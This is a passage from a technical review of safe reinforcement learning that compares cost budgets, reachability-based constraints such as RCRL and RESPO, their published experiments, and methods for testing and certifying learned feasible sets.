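The case for budgets is stronger than the safety examples suggest, because many limits concern a total. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that has to reach a charging station before its battery runs out. No single step uses a dangerous amount of energy, so the largest per-step consumption along the trajectory doesn't help predict whether the car will arrive. Gearbox wear also accumulates, as does minor damage that an operator would rather pay for than prevent regardless of expense.

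A cost budget can also be used when noise leaves no state feasible in the strict sense. Suppose one system has an unavoidable violation probability of 0.0001 per step and another has 0.001. At $\gamma = 0.99$, their expected discounted costs are 0.01 and 0.1. Only the first system meets a budget of 0.05, which is probably what the designer wanted.

The theory for cost budgets is also further along. Yu, Bae and Lee study a learner that runs without resets in a problem with finitely many states and actions. They show that, with high probability, its regret (the reward it loses relative to the best policy that meets the constraint) and its accumulated constraint violation grow no faster than the square root of the number of steps, up to logarithmic factors. With a hundred times as many steps, the bound on the average loss per step is about ten times smaller. The convergence theorems for RCRL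 and RESPO don't give a rate.

This result doesn't apply to a zero budget, because it assumes that some policy meets the constraint with room to spare (the Slater condition), and no policy can have a cost below zero. Its measure of violation also lets a surplus at one time cancel a violation at another, which is fine for energy use but not for collisions.

A cost budget is also easier to implement with existing software. Sootla and colleagues could take budget-constrained versions of three standard algorithms, including PPO and SAC, from an existing code package. Someone who wants a multiplier network has more to build and tune.

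### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

The two options overlap, because $h$ can also encode a budget, as Yu and colleagues noted. The state then includes the remaining budget $z$, and $h = -z$. Costs only reduce $z$, so $h$ is largest at the end, and the safety value is the total future cost minus the current budget. If the electric car has 7 kilowatt-hours left and needs 8 to reach the charger, $h$ is −7 but the safety value is 1, so the car is already infeasible even though its battery still has charge.

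*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares policies with and without a counter of this kind on a small test problem. Each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, until the agent goes right. With a strict damage limit of 5, the best policy moves left exactly five times. A policy without a counter, limited to an average damage of 5, moves left with probability 5/6 each time. Both earn an average reward of 5, but the second exceeds 5 units of damage in about a third of its episodes.

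Sootla and colleagues turned the idea into a general method. They track

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}, \qquad z_0 = \eta,$$

where $c_t$ is the safety cost and $\gamma_c$ its discount. As long as $z$ is non-negative, the agent receives the ordinary task cost. Once $z$ is negative, it receives a large constant penalty $n$ at every step. Any standard algorithm can then solve the problem without a multiplier. In the limit of an infinite penalty, an optimal policy with a finite expected cost stays within the budget with probability 1, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats as a separate problem from limiting the average.

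The division by $\gamma_c$ shows how discounting can allow a late violation. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $\gamma_c = 0.99$, the remaining budget grows by about 1 percent on every step without a cost, and from step 299 onwards it is large enough to cover a whole violation. Sootla and colleagues set $\gamma_c = 1$ in their experiments, which prevents this growth.

Because the budget is part of the state, one policy can work for several budgets. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those values, though a few runs went over budget. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept policies within budget more reliably. The penalty $n$ needs tuning, much like RCRL's multiplier cap. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but some runs went over again at values of 10,000 and above. In the harder Safety Gym tasks,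 a few trajectories still exceeded the budget, so the ideal solution stays within budget with probability 1 but the trained network may not.

The method also stops discouraging violations once the budget runs out, because the penalty is then $n$ at every step whatever the agent does. It does not prevent violations during training either. A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), proposes to reduce those by adjusting the initial budget as training proceeds.

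Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, use reachability more directly. From a fixed dataset, they learn the lowest cost that any policy could achieve after each action, $Q_c^*(s,a)$, and permit an action only if this cost is within the remaining budget. The policy then maximizes reward among the permitted actions. The cost critic doesn't depend on that policy, so training needs no multiplier and doesn't have to balance reward against safety. If the dynamics are deterministic and the budget is zero, the states with a permitted action are exactly the largest feasible set. In practice, the zero threshold would need some tolerance, because a learned critic's estimates are rarely exactly zero.

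Tracking the exact remaining budget fails when transitions are random. Suppose 0.5 of the budget is left and the only available action leads with equal probability to a future cost of 0 or 1. The expected cost is 0.5, which is within the budget, so the agent may take the action. If the future cost turns out to be 1, the agent has only 0.5 left and no permitted action. Assigning a budget of 1 to that branch and 0 to the other would keep the average at 0.5 and leave a permitted action in both. Brahmanage and Kumar also track something other than the exact remainder in random problems. Their method limits the expected cost, so individual runs can still exceed the limit.

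Yu, Bae and Lee also put the accumulated violation into the state, but they penalize it gradually. An action that adds to the total loses some reward, and the penalty per unit rises with the total up to a fixed maximum. This penalty rate acts as a multiplier, but the rule that sets it is fixed, so the rate changes only with the state. An ordinary multiplier changes during training, which changes the reward that the learner is trying to maximize.

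### A reachability cost under a budget

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) combines the two approaches the other way round, with reachability inside the budget. The goal is for a car on a slippery road to steer around an obstacle without skidding. The function $h$ is a smoothed maximum of two margins, one for the distance to the obstacle and one for the car's stability.

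They first learn the optimal safety value from driving data. Five professional drivers performed more than 300 avoidance maneuvers, which yielded about 4.4 million samples after augmentation. The learned value $V$ then defines a cost,

$$c = \min\{\max\{V/\epsilon,\ 0\},\ 1\},$$

where $\epsilon$ sets how quickly the cost rises. It is zero inside the learned feasible set and positive outside, even if the car hasn't hit anything yet. SAC trains the steering policy with a budget of 1.0 on the discounted sum of these costs, at $\gamma = 0.99$. A PID controller adjusts the single multiplier.

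Penalizing infeasibility rather than collision makes the budget much stricter. Suppose the car leaves the feasible set at step 80 and crashes at step 100. A 0/1 collision cost would add 0.37, which is within the budget. If the reachability cost is at its maximum from step 80 through step 100, it adds 8.5. However, the constraint still limits only the average cost, so it would allow this in about one run in nine.

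Jiang and colleagues compared the full method with two reduced versions in simulation, using ten random seeds.

| Version | Runs without collision | Runs reaching the target | Highest safety value | Mean steering angle (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 100% | −0.019 | 0.093 |
| Cost based on the present $h$ | 100% | 70% | −0.001 | 0.103 |
| Ordinary multiplier update | 100% | 90% | −0.017 | 0.115 |

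No version collided with the obstacle. The benefit of looking ahead appeared afterwards, when the car had to return to its lane without leaving the road or turning too far. The evidence for this benefit is thin. If each seed counts as one run, and the full method and the version without reachability had three failures between them, all three would fall on the version without reachability about one time in ten by chance. Measuring safety by the safety value also favors the full method, which trained on it. The evidence for the PID controller is a difference of one run. Sootla and colleagues had found that a PID controller made training more stable on their tasks but left the final performance about the same.

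Jiang and colleagues then tested the policy in a real car at about 15 metres per second, with electronic stability control switched off. They reported a peak sideways speed of 0.67 metres per second for the learned policy, compared with 1.24 for a conventional planner and tracking controller. The peak yaw rate, the speed at which the car turns about its vertical axis, was 15.5 degrees per second with the learned policy and 32.1 with the conventional system.

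A single multiplier may be enough here because the problem varies little, with one stationary obstacle on a straight road. Jiang and colleagues didn't test a multiplier network or a constraint at each state, so their results are no reason to prefer the hybrid where starting states differ more.

### Matching the constraint to the problem

| Situation | Reasonable choice | What to check |
|---|---|---|
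| A single violation is unacceptable and the dynamics are nearly deterministic | Reachability constraint with a multiplier network | Coverage of the starting states; length of the discount horizon |
| Noise makes some risk unavoidable | Limit on the probability of violation within a fixed time | Tolerated probability; differences between starting states |
| Episodes often start outside the feasible set but can return | RESPO | Whether the discount is close enough to 1 |
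| Harm adds up and only the average matters | Cost budget with one multiplier | Unavoidable cost; spread between runs |
| Harm adds up and every run must stay within the limit | Remaining budget as a state variable | No discount on costs; behavior once the budget is gone |
| Starting states are similar and data for learning a feasible set exist | Reachability cost under a budget | Accuracy of the learned set |

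## What the published experiments found

The RCRL and RESPO papers cover a dozen simulated tasks between them, but only the double integrator appears in both. Most of their results are learning curves, which show how the methods rank but give few exact numbers.

### The double integrator against a numerical solution

Yu and colleagues started with the double integrator because a level-set solver, which solves the reachability equation on a grid, can compute its largest feasible set. They compared that set with the one RCRL learned and with two sets from model predictive control, which plans a short sequence of actions at every step. One controller constrained the final state of each plan, and the other used a barrier function. RCRL's set closely matched the solver's. So did the set from the final-state constraint, apart from some discretization error, but the barrier function gave a smaller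 set.

This is RCRL's only test with a known answer. It is a fair test because less than half of the safe set is feasible, so a critic that had only learned $h$ would be visibly wrong. But the comparison is given only as a picture, with no error rate. The discount alone can move the boundary by about half a unit at speed 2, which is hard to see on an axis ten units long.

The test is less informative about trading reward against safety. The paper prints the reward as $\|s\|^2 + a^2$, which would reward the point for moving towards its limits. More likely, this is a cost with the minus sign left out. In that case, the best policy moves the point towards the origin and slows it down, so reward and safety rarely conflict.

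### The drone in the corridor

The reward and the constraint conflict in the drone task. The drone has to stay between heights 0.5 and 1.5 while it tracks a circle of radius 1 centred at height 1. About 240 of the circle's 360 waypoints lie outside that range, so a drone that tracked them perfectly would break the constraint two-thirds of the time. The reward subtracts ten times the squared height error at every step. Over a full lap, a drone that never leaves the range therefore loses at least 311 points, and one that stays at height 1 loses at least 1,800.

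Yu and colleagues trained RAC, the off-policy version of RCRL, and four baselines built on the same SAC code, with five independent runs each. RAC ended with no constraint violations and, by their account, near-optimal tracking inside the corridor. None of the baselines achieved both, though much of this was due to the baselines' settings.

The barrier-function policy never broke the constraint, but it only moved sideways. Its rule, $\dot h + 0.1h \le 0$, limits the drone's climbing speed to a tenth of its distance from the ceiling. The limit is 0.05 at mid-height and 0.1 at the floor, while the drone's starting speeds go up to 1.5. Yu and colleagues' plots match this calculation, showing that the rule rejects the whole corridor at a vertical speed of 1 in either direction.

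The safety-index policy flew above the ceiling and also moved sideways. With the listed settings, the index is $0.1 - (-h)^2 + \dot h$. The square removes the sign of $h$, so a drone hovering 0.32 above the ceiling gets the same index as one hovering 0.32 below it, and both count as safe. If the code follows the printed formula, this baseline was bound to treat some violations as safe.

Reward shaping, which subtracts a fixed multiple of $h$ (here 0.5) from the reward, tracked the circle well but often broke the constraint. At the top of the circle, the best compromise between height error and penalty is only 0.025 below the waypoint, far outside the corridor. A multiple of 10 would keep the drone at the ceiling there. But because $h$ is signed, that penalty would also pull the drone towards the middle when it is already safe. With a waypoint at height 1.5, it would fly at 1. The last baseline,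 a cost budget with a single multiplier, also earned more reward than RAC but violated the constraint many times. Yu and colleagues don't list the budget they gave it.

RAC solved a task that poorly chosen barriers and penalties did not solve, but the experiment doesn't show how well-tuned ones would have done. A designer who knew the drone's dynamics could pick a much less restrictive barrier, although part of RCRL's appeal is that the designer doesn't need to know them.

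The evaluation is also easier than the training. Yu and colleagues tested each policy from four starting points, $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(0, 0.53)$ and $(0, 1.47)$, with the drone at rest. Hovering is safe from all four. The last two are just 0.03 from a limit, but no test starts with the drone moving towards a limit, when its state could be safe but not feasible.

Even for a moving drone, that difference is small here. With units of metres and seconds, gravity stops a level drone climbing at 1 metre per second within about 0.05 metres, a twentieth of the corridor's height. RAC's learned set shrinks near the limit the drone is approaching, as it should, but Yu and colleagues had no numerical solution to compare it with, so whether it shrinks by the right amount is unknown.

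### Navigation from sensor readings

The third test used Safety-Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots must reach a goal without touching obstacles. The point and car robots each receive 76 numbers as observations, and a four-legged robot with 12 controls receives 112. The on-policy version of RCRL estimated $h$ from the lidar distance to the nearest obstacle. The baselines were ordinary PPO, PPO with a cost budget, and PPO with the same two hand-made constraints as in the drone task.

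The curves show that RCRL had the fewest violations, with returns that matched or exceeded those of the other constrained methods. The violation rates of the barrier-function and safety-index policies fluctuated near zero but did not converge to it. Both baselines also used a multiplier network, so the comparison provides some evidence about the effect of the learned safety value but none about the effect of the network.

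### RESPO on six benchmark tasks

Ganai and colleagues compared RESPO with eight other algorithms on six tasks, with five seeds and 9 million environment interactions per run. The eight were RCRL, a barrier-function method, four budget methods, unconstrained PPO and *Feasible Actor-Critic*, the 2021 method with a multiplier network and a cumulative cost, here with its cost limit set to zero. The paper reports the results as curves, so the table describes those for RESPO and RCRL in words.

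| Task | Constraint | RESPO | RCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal | Avoid hazards and fragile objects | Highest reward of the safe methods, some violations | Low reward, few violations |
| PointButton | Avoid moving objects, hazards and wrong buttons | High reward, among the fewest violations | Slightly more reward, over three times RESPO's violations |
| BallRun | Keep to a speed limit and inside boundaries | High reward, almost no violations | High reward, many violations |
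| DroneCircle | Stay between two boundaries | High reward, almost no violations | Low reward, few violations |
| HalfCheetah | Don't run past a line behind the start | Highest reward of the safe methods, no violations | High reward, very many violations |
| Reacher | Keep a robot arm out of a region | Decent reward, second-fewest violations | High reward, very many violations |

RESPO's advantage over the budget methods was less uniform. PPO with a single multiplier earned more reward than RESPO in DroneCircle, but its violations were well above RESPO's and near its allowed limit. RESPO also kept violating the constraint at a low rate in the two Safety Gym tasks, CarGoal and PointButton. Ganai and colleagues call the CarGoal rate acceptable under the benchmark's cost threshold, which RESPO is not given. The threshold is a reasonable basis for comparison with budget methods, but meeting it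 is not the persistent safety that RESPO is designed to achieve.

HalfCheetah is an unusual version of a standard task. The reward counts distance in either direction, and running backwards is easier to learn, but the constraint forbids running backwards past a certain line. A policy can therefore avoid all violations by running forwards, without having to find the edge of a complicated feasible set.

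Ganai and colleagues added noise to the transitions only in DroneCircle, with a strength of 5 percent. The other results count as tests under randomness mainly because the policies are random.

In the two-drone tunnel, RESPO's upper drone moves aside for the lower one and then drops steeply to reach its own goal. RCRL, *Feasible Actor-Critic* and the single-multiplier method, which have no way to rank their constraints, all collide with the wall. This outcome supports RESPO's ranking, but it is not evidence that RESPO handles a single constraint better. The paper shows trajectories but gives no collision rates.

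### What the ablations separate

Ganai and colleagues ran ablations, which change one part of a method to find out what that part contributes. They first changed the learning rate of the REF, the network that estimates the probability of a violation. At ten times or a tenth of the normal rate, reward fell by around half and violations stayed about the same. At a hundred times or a hundredth of the normal rate, reward fell almost to zero.

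This fits the theory, which requires the REF's learning rate to be lower than the policy's and higher than the multiplier's. But the normal REF rate starts at only twice the multiplier's and a third of the policy's, so even the smaller changes put it outside that range. How much the exact value matters within the range is still unknown. Because the policy's rate is only six times the multiplier's, anyone who retunes the policy's rate may have to retune the REF's as well.

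In the second ablation they kept the REF but replaced the cumulative cost with RCRL's safety value. Rewards were decent and violations very high. Together with the main experiments, this gives all four combinations of two design choices:

| | Multiplier network | REF with one multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Safety value (worst violation) | RCRL: either high reward and many violations, or little of both | Decent reward, very many violations |
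| Cumulative cost | *Feasible Actor-Critic*: few violations, usually low reward | RESPO: high reward, few violations |

On this interpretation, the safety value accounts for most of the violations, and the multiplier network accounts for much of the lost reward. Ganai and colleagues observed that the average multiplier in *Feasible Actor-Critic* grew to nine times RESPO's single multiplier. This is consistent with the interpretation, since a multiplier can never fall when the cost limit is zero.

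The last variant dropped the REF and used a single multiplier with a budget of zero. It had few violations and almost no reward. Later results suggest that this collapse isn't inevitable. *Safe Score Matching* includes a fixed-layout version of CarGoal, where SAC with a single multiplier got a reward of 30.9 with a budget of 5 and 29.0 with a budget of 0. A more flexible diffusion policy, which builds each action by removing noise in several steps, got 36.3 with either budget. At a budget of zero, its average cost was 1.27, close to the 1.00 of the paper's own reachability method. All of these costs are above zero, so the updates were still pushing the multiplier up when training stopped. The reward a policy keeps under a zero budget probably depends on how fast the multiplier grows and how long training lasts.

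### Why RCRL's results differ between the papers

RCRL has the fewest violations in its own paper, but in the RESPO paper it is too cautious in some tasks and violates constraints in others. It was too cautious in the task with added noise, and its worst violations came in BallRun, HalfCheetah and Reacher, where Ganai and colleagues describe no added noise. Random dynamics therefore don't seem to explain those violations, even though RCRL assumes there are none.

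Random policies are a better candidate. Yu and colleagues train a random policy but evaluate only its average action. If the average action keeps a ball exactly at its speed limit, the ball never breaks the limit without noise, but symmetric noise in its speed would make it do so about half the time. RCRL pushes the policy to the boundary of the feasible set wherever reward lies beyond it, so noise is more likely to cause violations than with a method that keeps a margin from the boundary.

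The constraint function probably matters even more. Yu and colleagues used a signed $h$, while RESPO's framework uses the violation loss, so there the safety value gives no credit for margin and registers only the worst violation. Take an episode of 1,000 steps and a 0/1 loss. If a policy reduces its chance of a violation from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per step, the expected number of violations falls from 10 to 1. The expected maximum falls only from almost 1 to 0.63. (With a discount of 0.99 it would fall from 0.50 to 0.09, which is a much clearer signal. RCRL's own on-policy version fits the undiscounted maximum.)

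A safety value that never goes below zero also prevents RCRL's multipliers from decreasing. The policy ends up with low reward and few violations where the multipliers grow quickly, and with high reward and many violations where they grow slowly. Both extremes appear in the results. This explanation is a conjecture, but rerunning RCRL on the same six tasks with a signed $h$ would be an easy way to test it.

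The effect of tuning is harder to judge. Ganai and colleagues ran RCRL and the other multiplier methods on one code base with shared settings, which is fair in one sense but may not suit each method equally. Their starting learning rate for the multiplier was half what Yu and colleagues used in Safety-Gym, while the policy's rate was the same. That difference seems too small to turn the best method into one of the worst. The barrier-function baseline did badly in both papers, and each paper's own method came out ahead.

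The tasks also differ. Yu and colleagues' navigation tasks have one type of obstacle each, while CarGoal combines hazards with fragile objects and PointButton adds moving obstacles. Yu and colleagues also started episodes in the drone task from a wide range of positions and speeds, which gave the safety critic plenty of data near the limits. Neither paper varies the starting states to measure how much this helps.

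### Later comparisons

*Safe Score Matching*, from September 2026, has the most detailed results for both methods. Its method, SSM, trains a diffusion policy with a learned safety value and has no multiplier. The comparison isn't fully independent, because Sylvia Herbert is an author of both this paper and the RESPO paper. The paper shares no authors with the RCRL paper.

Two of its tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety-Gym. A simulated cheetah and a swimmer earn reward for moving forwards but must stay below a speed limit. The cost is the number of steps over the limit in a 1,000-step episode. The other baselines are CAL and ALGD, which both use a cost budget of 25. The table gives means and standard deviations over five seeds.

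| Method | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost | Swimmer reward | Swimmer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSM | 2,754 ± 13 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 45 ± 6 | 0.5 ± 0.4 |
| RESPO | 2,323 ± 323 | 8.4 ± 3.9 | 37 ± 1 | 8.4 ± 1.3 |
| RAC | 5,014 ± 3,781 | 391.7 ± 536.3 | 75 ± 57 | 14.5 ± 28.4 |
| CAL | 2,631 ± 107 | 28.3 ± 12.5 | 31 ± 7 | 27.9 ± 21.3 |
| ALGD | 2,695 ± 99 | 42.0 ± 39.7 | 49 ± 4 | 6.5 ± 2.4 |

RAC's average on HalfCheetah is not representative of any of its runs. In two of the five seeds, the multiplier fell to about zero, and the policy then broke the speed limit at almost every step. The mean and standard deviation match two seeds with a cost of 979 and three with a cost of 0. The other three runs were therefore about as safe as SSM and safer than RESPO, with an average reward of at least 2,250.

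At 25, 50 and 75 percent of training, RAC's mean cost was about 196 with a standard deviation of about 438, which is the pattern expected if one seed out of five had failed. So one seed had failed by 250,000 steps, and a second failed between 750,000 steps and the end of training at 1 million.

Unlike a multiplier that can only rise, one trained with a signed $h$ falls while the policy stays well below the speed limit, and a softplus output near zero may not recover when the policy speeds up. Zhang and colleagues describe multiplier networks losing penalties that are still needed, which could have the same effect. Either problem would explain a late failure after a long safe stretch.

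Poor tuning is a less convincing explanation for weak results here than usual. RAC's reference settings were meant for runs of 3 million steps, so the researchers retuned it for 1 million, using separate seeds and a selection rule fixed in advance. However, they report that earlier results on the reporting seeds partly influenced the candidate settings. RESPO ran in its official implementation for 10 million steps, ten times as many as the others. After 1 million steps, its HalfCheetah reward was only 447. RESPO was the steadier of the two original methods, but it exceeded the speed limit on about 8 steps per episode in both tasks. SSM's results show that a policy can avoid nearly all of these violations.

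*Safe Score Matching* also repeats the drone task from the RCRL paper almost unchanged, with the same corridor, a circular reference and the same error weights. SSM tracked the circle best. To measure safety, each method labelled a set of starting states as safe or unsafe, and each label was checked by simulating the method's own policy from that state. Precision is the share of states labelled safe that really were safe, and coverage is the share of the whole set that was labelled safe. RESPO scored higher than SSM on both measures in this task.

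On a nine-variable drone that has to settle at a target, SSM had the highest precision, while RESPO held its position slightly more accurately over the last 50 steps. SSM converged in 1 million training steps, compared with 4 million for RAC and 6 million for RESPO. On a simulated F-16 that has to reach a low altitude and hold it, RAC came close to SSM's success rate but labelled more unsafe states as safe. These three comparisons use each method's best checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved during training, so they would hide a late collapse like the one on HalfCheetah.

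Other papers use only RESPO as a baseline. *EigenSafe* (2025), which proposes another way of learning safety probabilities, compares its method with RESPO on modified versions of four standard tasks, including one where a cheetah must keep its torso low and one where a hopper must keep its torso high. It reports a better balance of safety and performance than RESPO and attributes this to more accurate safety estimates.

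*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) tests RESPO as one of five baselines in seven environments. In four of these environments, the cost is 0/1 and the episode ends at the first violation. These tasks can't test RESPO's main improvement on RCRL. If the violation happens at step $T$, the discounted sum of costs and the discounted safety value both equal $\gamma^T$, and there is no later step at which to return to the feasible set.

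*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests RESPO on a task it wasn't designed for, which is to reach a goal safely at the lowest total cost. To make RESPO applicable, the researchers rewrote the problem with a cost threshold, tried three settings and reported the best one. A poor result for RESPO would therefore reflect the rewritten problem as well as the method.

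### What the experiments leave unmeasured

RCRL's central claim is that it recovers the largest feasible set, but only the experiment on the two-dimensional double integrator checks how many feasible states the learned set leaves out. Precision and coverage can't measure this because they depend on runs of the method's own policy. If that policy crashes from a state where a better one would be safe, and the critic labels the state unsafe, the label counts as correct. A coverage of 50 percent could mean that half of the states are infeasible, or that the learned set excludes many states the method could have kept safe. The drone has six physical variables, which is about the limit for a grid solver, so at least a coarse reference solution might be possible there, but one isn't possible for a robot with 76 sensor readings.

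No published experiment isolates the effect of the multiplier network. Yu and colleagues compare it with a single multiplier only in baselines that also use a different constraint, and Ganai and colleagues replace it with the REF. An experiment that isolated it would keep RCRL's signed safety value and replace the network with one fixed penalty on positive values, which in theory can enforce the same constraints. The drone experiments and all of RESPO's use a discount factor of 0.99, so they don't show how far the discount moves the learned boundary.

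RESPO's other main claimed advantage is recovery from outside the feasible set. The evidence for this consists of trajectories from the double integrator. Ganai and colleagues give no success rates or recovery times for the larger tasks.

Most of these tests would also miss rare failures. *Safe Score Matching* evaluates each trained policy on 50 episodes per task in Safety-Gymnasium. Even if a policy completes all 50 without a violation, its chance of breaking the constraint in any given episode could still be almost 6 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

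## Testing a learned feasible set and acting on the result

A learned feasible set can include infeasible states, which is dangerous because an operator may start the robot in one of them. It can also exclude feasible states, in which case the robot avoids them and loses any reward available there.

A few runs without a violation are weak evidence about either error. A double-integrator policy that brakes at 0.25, half the available strength, never violates the constraint when started at rest from four positions inside the limits. The result would be the same if the critic labelled every state feasible, or none, because the test doesn't use the labels. Yu and colleagues' drone evaluation, which also uses four starts at rest, has the same weakness.

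### Comparing labels with outcomes

If the system is small enough for a grid solver, one can compute the largest feasible set and measure both errors as areas, which is better than comparing plots. For example, if the critic puts the double integrator's boundary half a unit too far out at every speed, about 6 percent of the states it labels feasible lead to a violation whatever the controller does.

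For larger systems, the practical test is to sample a state, record whether the critic labels it feasible, and run the policy from there to see whether it violates the constraint. Each rollout falls into one of four cells, depending on the critic's label and whether the policy violated the constraint.

| | No violation | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled feasible | Label confirmed for this policy, up to the length of the rollout | Dangerous error |
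| Labelled infeasible | Wasteful error | Unresolved |

A violation from a state labelled infeasible does not prove the label correct, because a different policy might have stayed safe. Suppose the critic predicts perfectly which states the half-strength braking policy keeps safe, and a tester draws 1,000 states uniformly from the safe set. About 298 are labelled feasible, and none of them fails. The other 702 all fail, so the table shows no errors of either kind. But full braking would keep about 124 of those 702 safe, so the learned set covers only 71 percent of the largest feasible set.

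Running other policies from the unresolved states, such as one trained only for safety, can help. If any of them stays safe from a state, the infeasible label there was too conservative. Repeated failures don't prove that a state is infeasible for every policy, and neither does a multiplier at its cap. A proof has to cover all possible actions, as a grid solution or a stopping-distance calculation does.

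Most errors lie near the predicted boundary, so the test should concentrate there. If the learned boundary is half a unit too far out, about 6 percent of the states in the learned set fail, and 20 rollouts drawn uniformly from the set miss the error 28 percent of the time. In a band one unit wide just inside the boundary, which makes up 14 percent of the set, about 43 percent of the states fail, so six rollouts drawn from the band miss the error only 3 percent of the time. The test should also include states just outside the boundary, where wasteful errors are likely.

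In more dimensions, the band consists of states whose safety value is slightly below zero. For a robot with 76 sensor readings, it makes sense to sample positions and speeds in the simulator and compute the readings from them, because most random combinations of readings don't correspond to any real scene.

Short rollouts can also miss the violations that the discount hides. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and equal margins, these violations are 69 or more steps away, so 50-step rollouts miss all of them. Repeating the test at 200 and 1,000 steps shows whether longer rollouts reveal new dangerous errors. If most of these errors involve late violations, the discount is a likely cause, while early violations suggest approximation errors or a critic that lags behind the policy.

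### What 300 rollouts without a violation prove

Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of the states labelled feasible would fail. The chance that $N$ independent rollouts all succeed is $(1-\epsilon)^N$. For $N = 300$, this chance is below 5 percent when $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.00994. If all 300 rollouts finish without a violation, the failure rate is therefore below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence.

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use the general version, which allows $k$ violations. With confidence $1-\beta$, the unsafe share is at most $\epsilon$ if

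$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta.$$

A single violation in 300 rollouts raises the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent, and bringing it back below 1 percent takes 473 rollouts in total. They also derive the bound from split conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to put error bounds on a model's predictions, and prove that the two approaches are equivalent.

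Conformal results are often reported as an average, which gives a higher figure than a confidence bound. After 300 rollouts without a violation, the average safe share is $300/301$, or 99.7 percent, while the 95 percent lower confidence bound is 99.0 percent.

The method needs a simulator and a policy but not the system's equations, and the number of rollouts doesn't depend on the dimension. Lin and Bansal tested it on three cars avoiding each other, with nine state variables, and on a rocket landing, with six. They set $\beta$ to $10^{-16}$, which makes the confidence level nearly 100 percent. Bounding the unsafe share at 0.001 percent then takes about 3.7 million rollouts without a violation. Their safety values cover a fixed time horizon, so the bound doesn't extend to persistent safety.

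Several things can invalidate the bound or make it mean less than it seems to:

- It holds only for the distribution that the test sampled. If deployment visits some states up to ten times as often as the test did, a bound of 1 percent becomes 10 percent.
- The rollouts have to be independent. A thousand steps of one trajectory count as one test.
- A tester who tries ten thresholds and reports the best one needs 99.5 percent confidence for each, which takes 528 rollouts without a violation instead of 299.
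- With random dynamics, a failure rate of 1 percent could mean that one state in a hundred always fails or that every state fails once in a hundred runs. Only repeated rollouts from the same state can distinguish the two.

### Proving the labels for every state

A proof for every state avoids the dependence on a sampling distribution. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, reduce persistent safety to two conditions that involve at most one step. For a policy $\pi$, a learned safety value $V$ and the next state $s'$ under $\pi$, every state must satisfy

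$$V(s) \le 0 \Rightarrow h(s) \le 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad V(s) \le 0 \Rightarrow V(s') \le 0.$$

Every state in the learned set is then safe, and the next state is also in the set, so by induction the trajectory is safe forever. This holds even if $V$ is not the correct safety value.

Yang and colleagues check the conditions by using mixed-integer linear programming to search for a counterexample. A network of ReLU units is piecewise linear, because each unit either passes its input through or outputs zero. A yes-or-no variable for each undecided unit encodes this choice, so standard solvers can handle the search. If the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the conditions hold at every state. If it finds one, training continues on that state and the check starts again.

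The dynamics, the policy and the constraint function all have to be piecewise linear too. Yang and colleagues approximate any that aren't with networks, so the proof applies to the approximation, not the robot. Their nine tasks have two to six state variables, and their value networks have two hidden layers of 32 units. Verifying a fairly small network for a four-variable system could still take more than two hours. RCRL's drone networks have two layers of 256 units and take a 12-number state, so checking them this way would be much harder.

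Yang and colleagues' double-integrator example also shows the discount bias in practice. They pre-train with $\gamma = 0.9$, which hides violations seven steps away when the margins are equal, and the pre-trained set is larger than the true one. Fine-tuning on counterexamples shrinks the set, sometimes until it is empty. An empty set trivially satisfies both conditions, so the proof rules out including unsafe states but does not prevent safe states from being left out.

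In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) measured how many safe states the certified set left out. For each task, they drew 100,000 states, ran a fixed backup policy for 100 steps from each, and counted how many of the states from which the policy stayed safe were in the certified set. They compared two ways of finding counterexamples for training. The older method follows gradients to individual states, while theirs uses decision trees to find whole regions of violations and samples from them. The table gives means over three runs.

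| Task | State variables | Share certified, gradient search | Total time (s) | Share certified, region search | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 219 | 97.4% | 108 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 5,793 | 94.6% | 1,287 |
| Model race car | 4 | None | Over 9,000 | 61.6% | 1,729 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 45.9% | 8,326 | 45.0% | 1,970 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 7,955 | 69.9% | 1,732 |

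The certified set for the cart and pole omits more than half of the usable states. Clement and colleagues attribute this to their box-shaped regions, which fit the task's curved boundaries badly. The six-variable arm keeps a larger share of its states than either four-variable system, so the number of state variables alone doesn't determine the loss. The shares are relative to the backup policy, so they leave out states that only a better policy could save. They may also count as safe some states that fail after step 100.

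*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) addresses both errors by bounding how far the learned value can be from the true value. With the sign convention used here, if the difference is at most $\epsilon$ everywhere, every state with $V \le -\epsilon$ is feasible and every state with $V > \epsilon$ is infeasible under every policy. The states in between remain undecided. The method trains the network on the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, so it needs the equations of motion.

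*Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) checks after training whether the system can safely reach a goal from every state in a selected set of starting states, despite disturbances. This check may be enough for a user who always starts the robot in one small area.

### Changing the starts, the threshold or the policies

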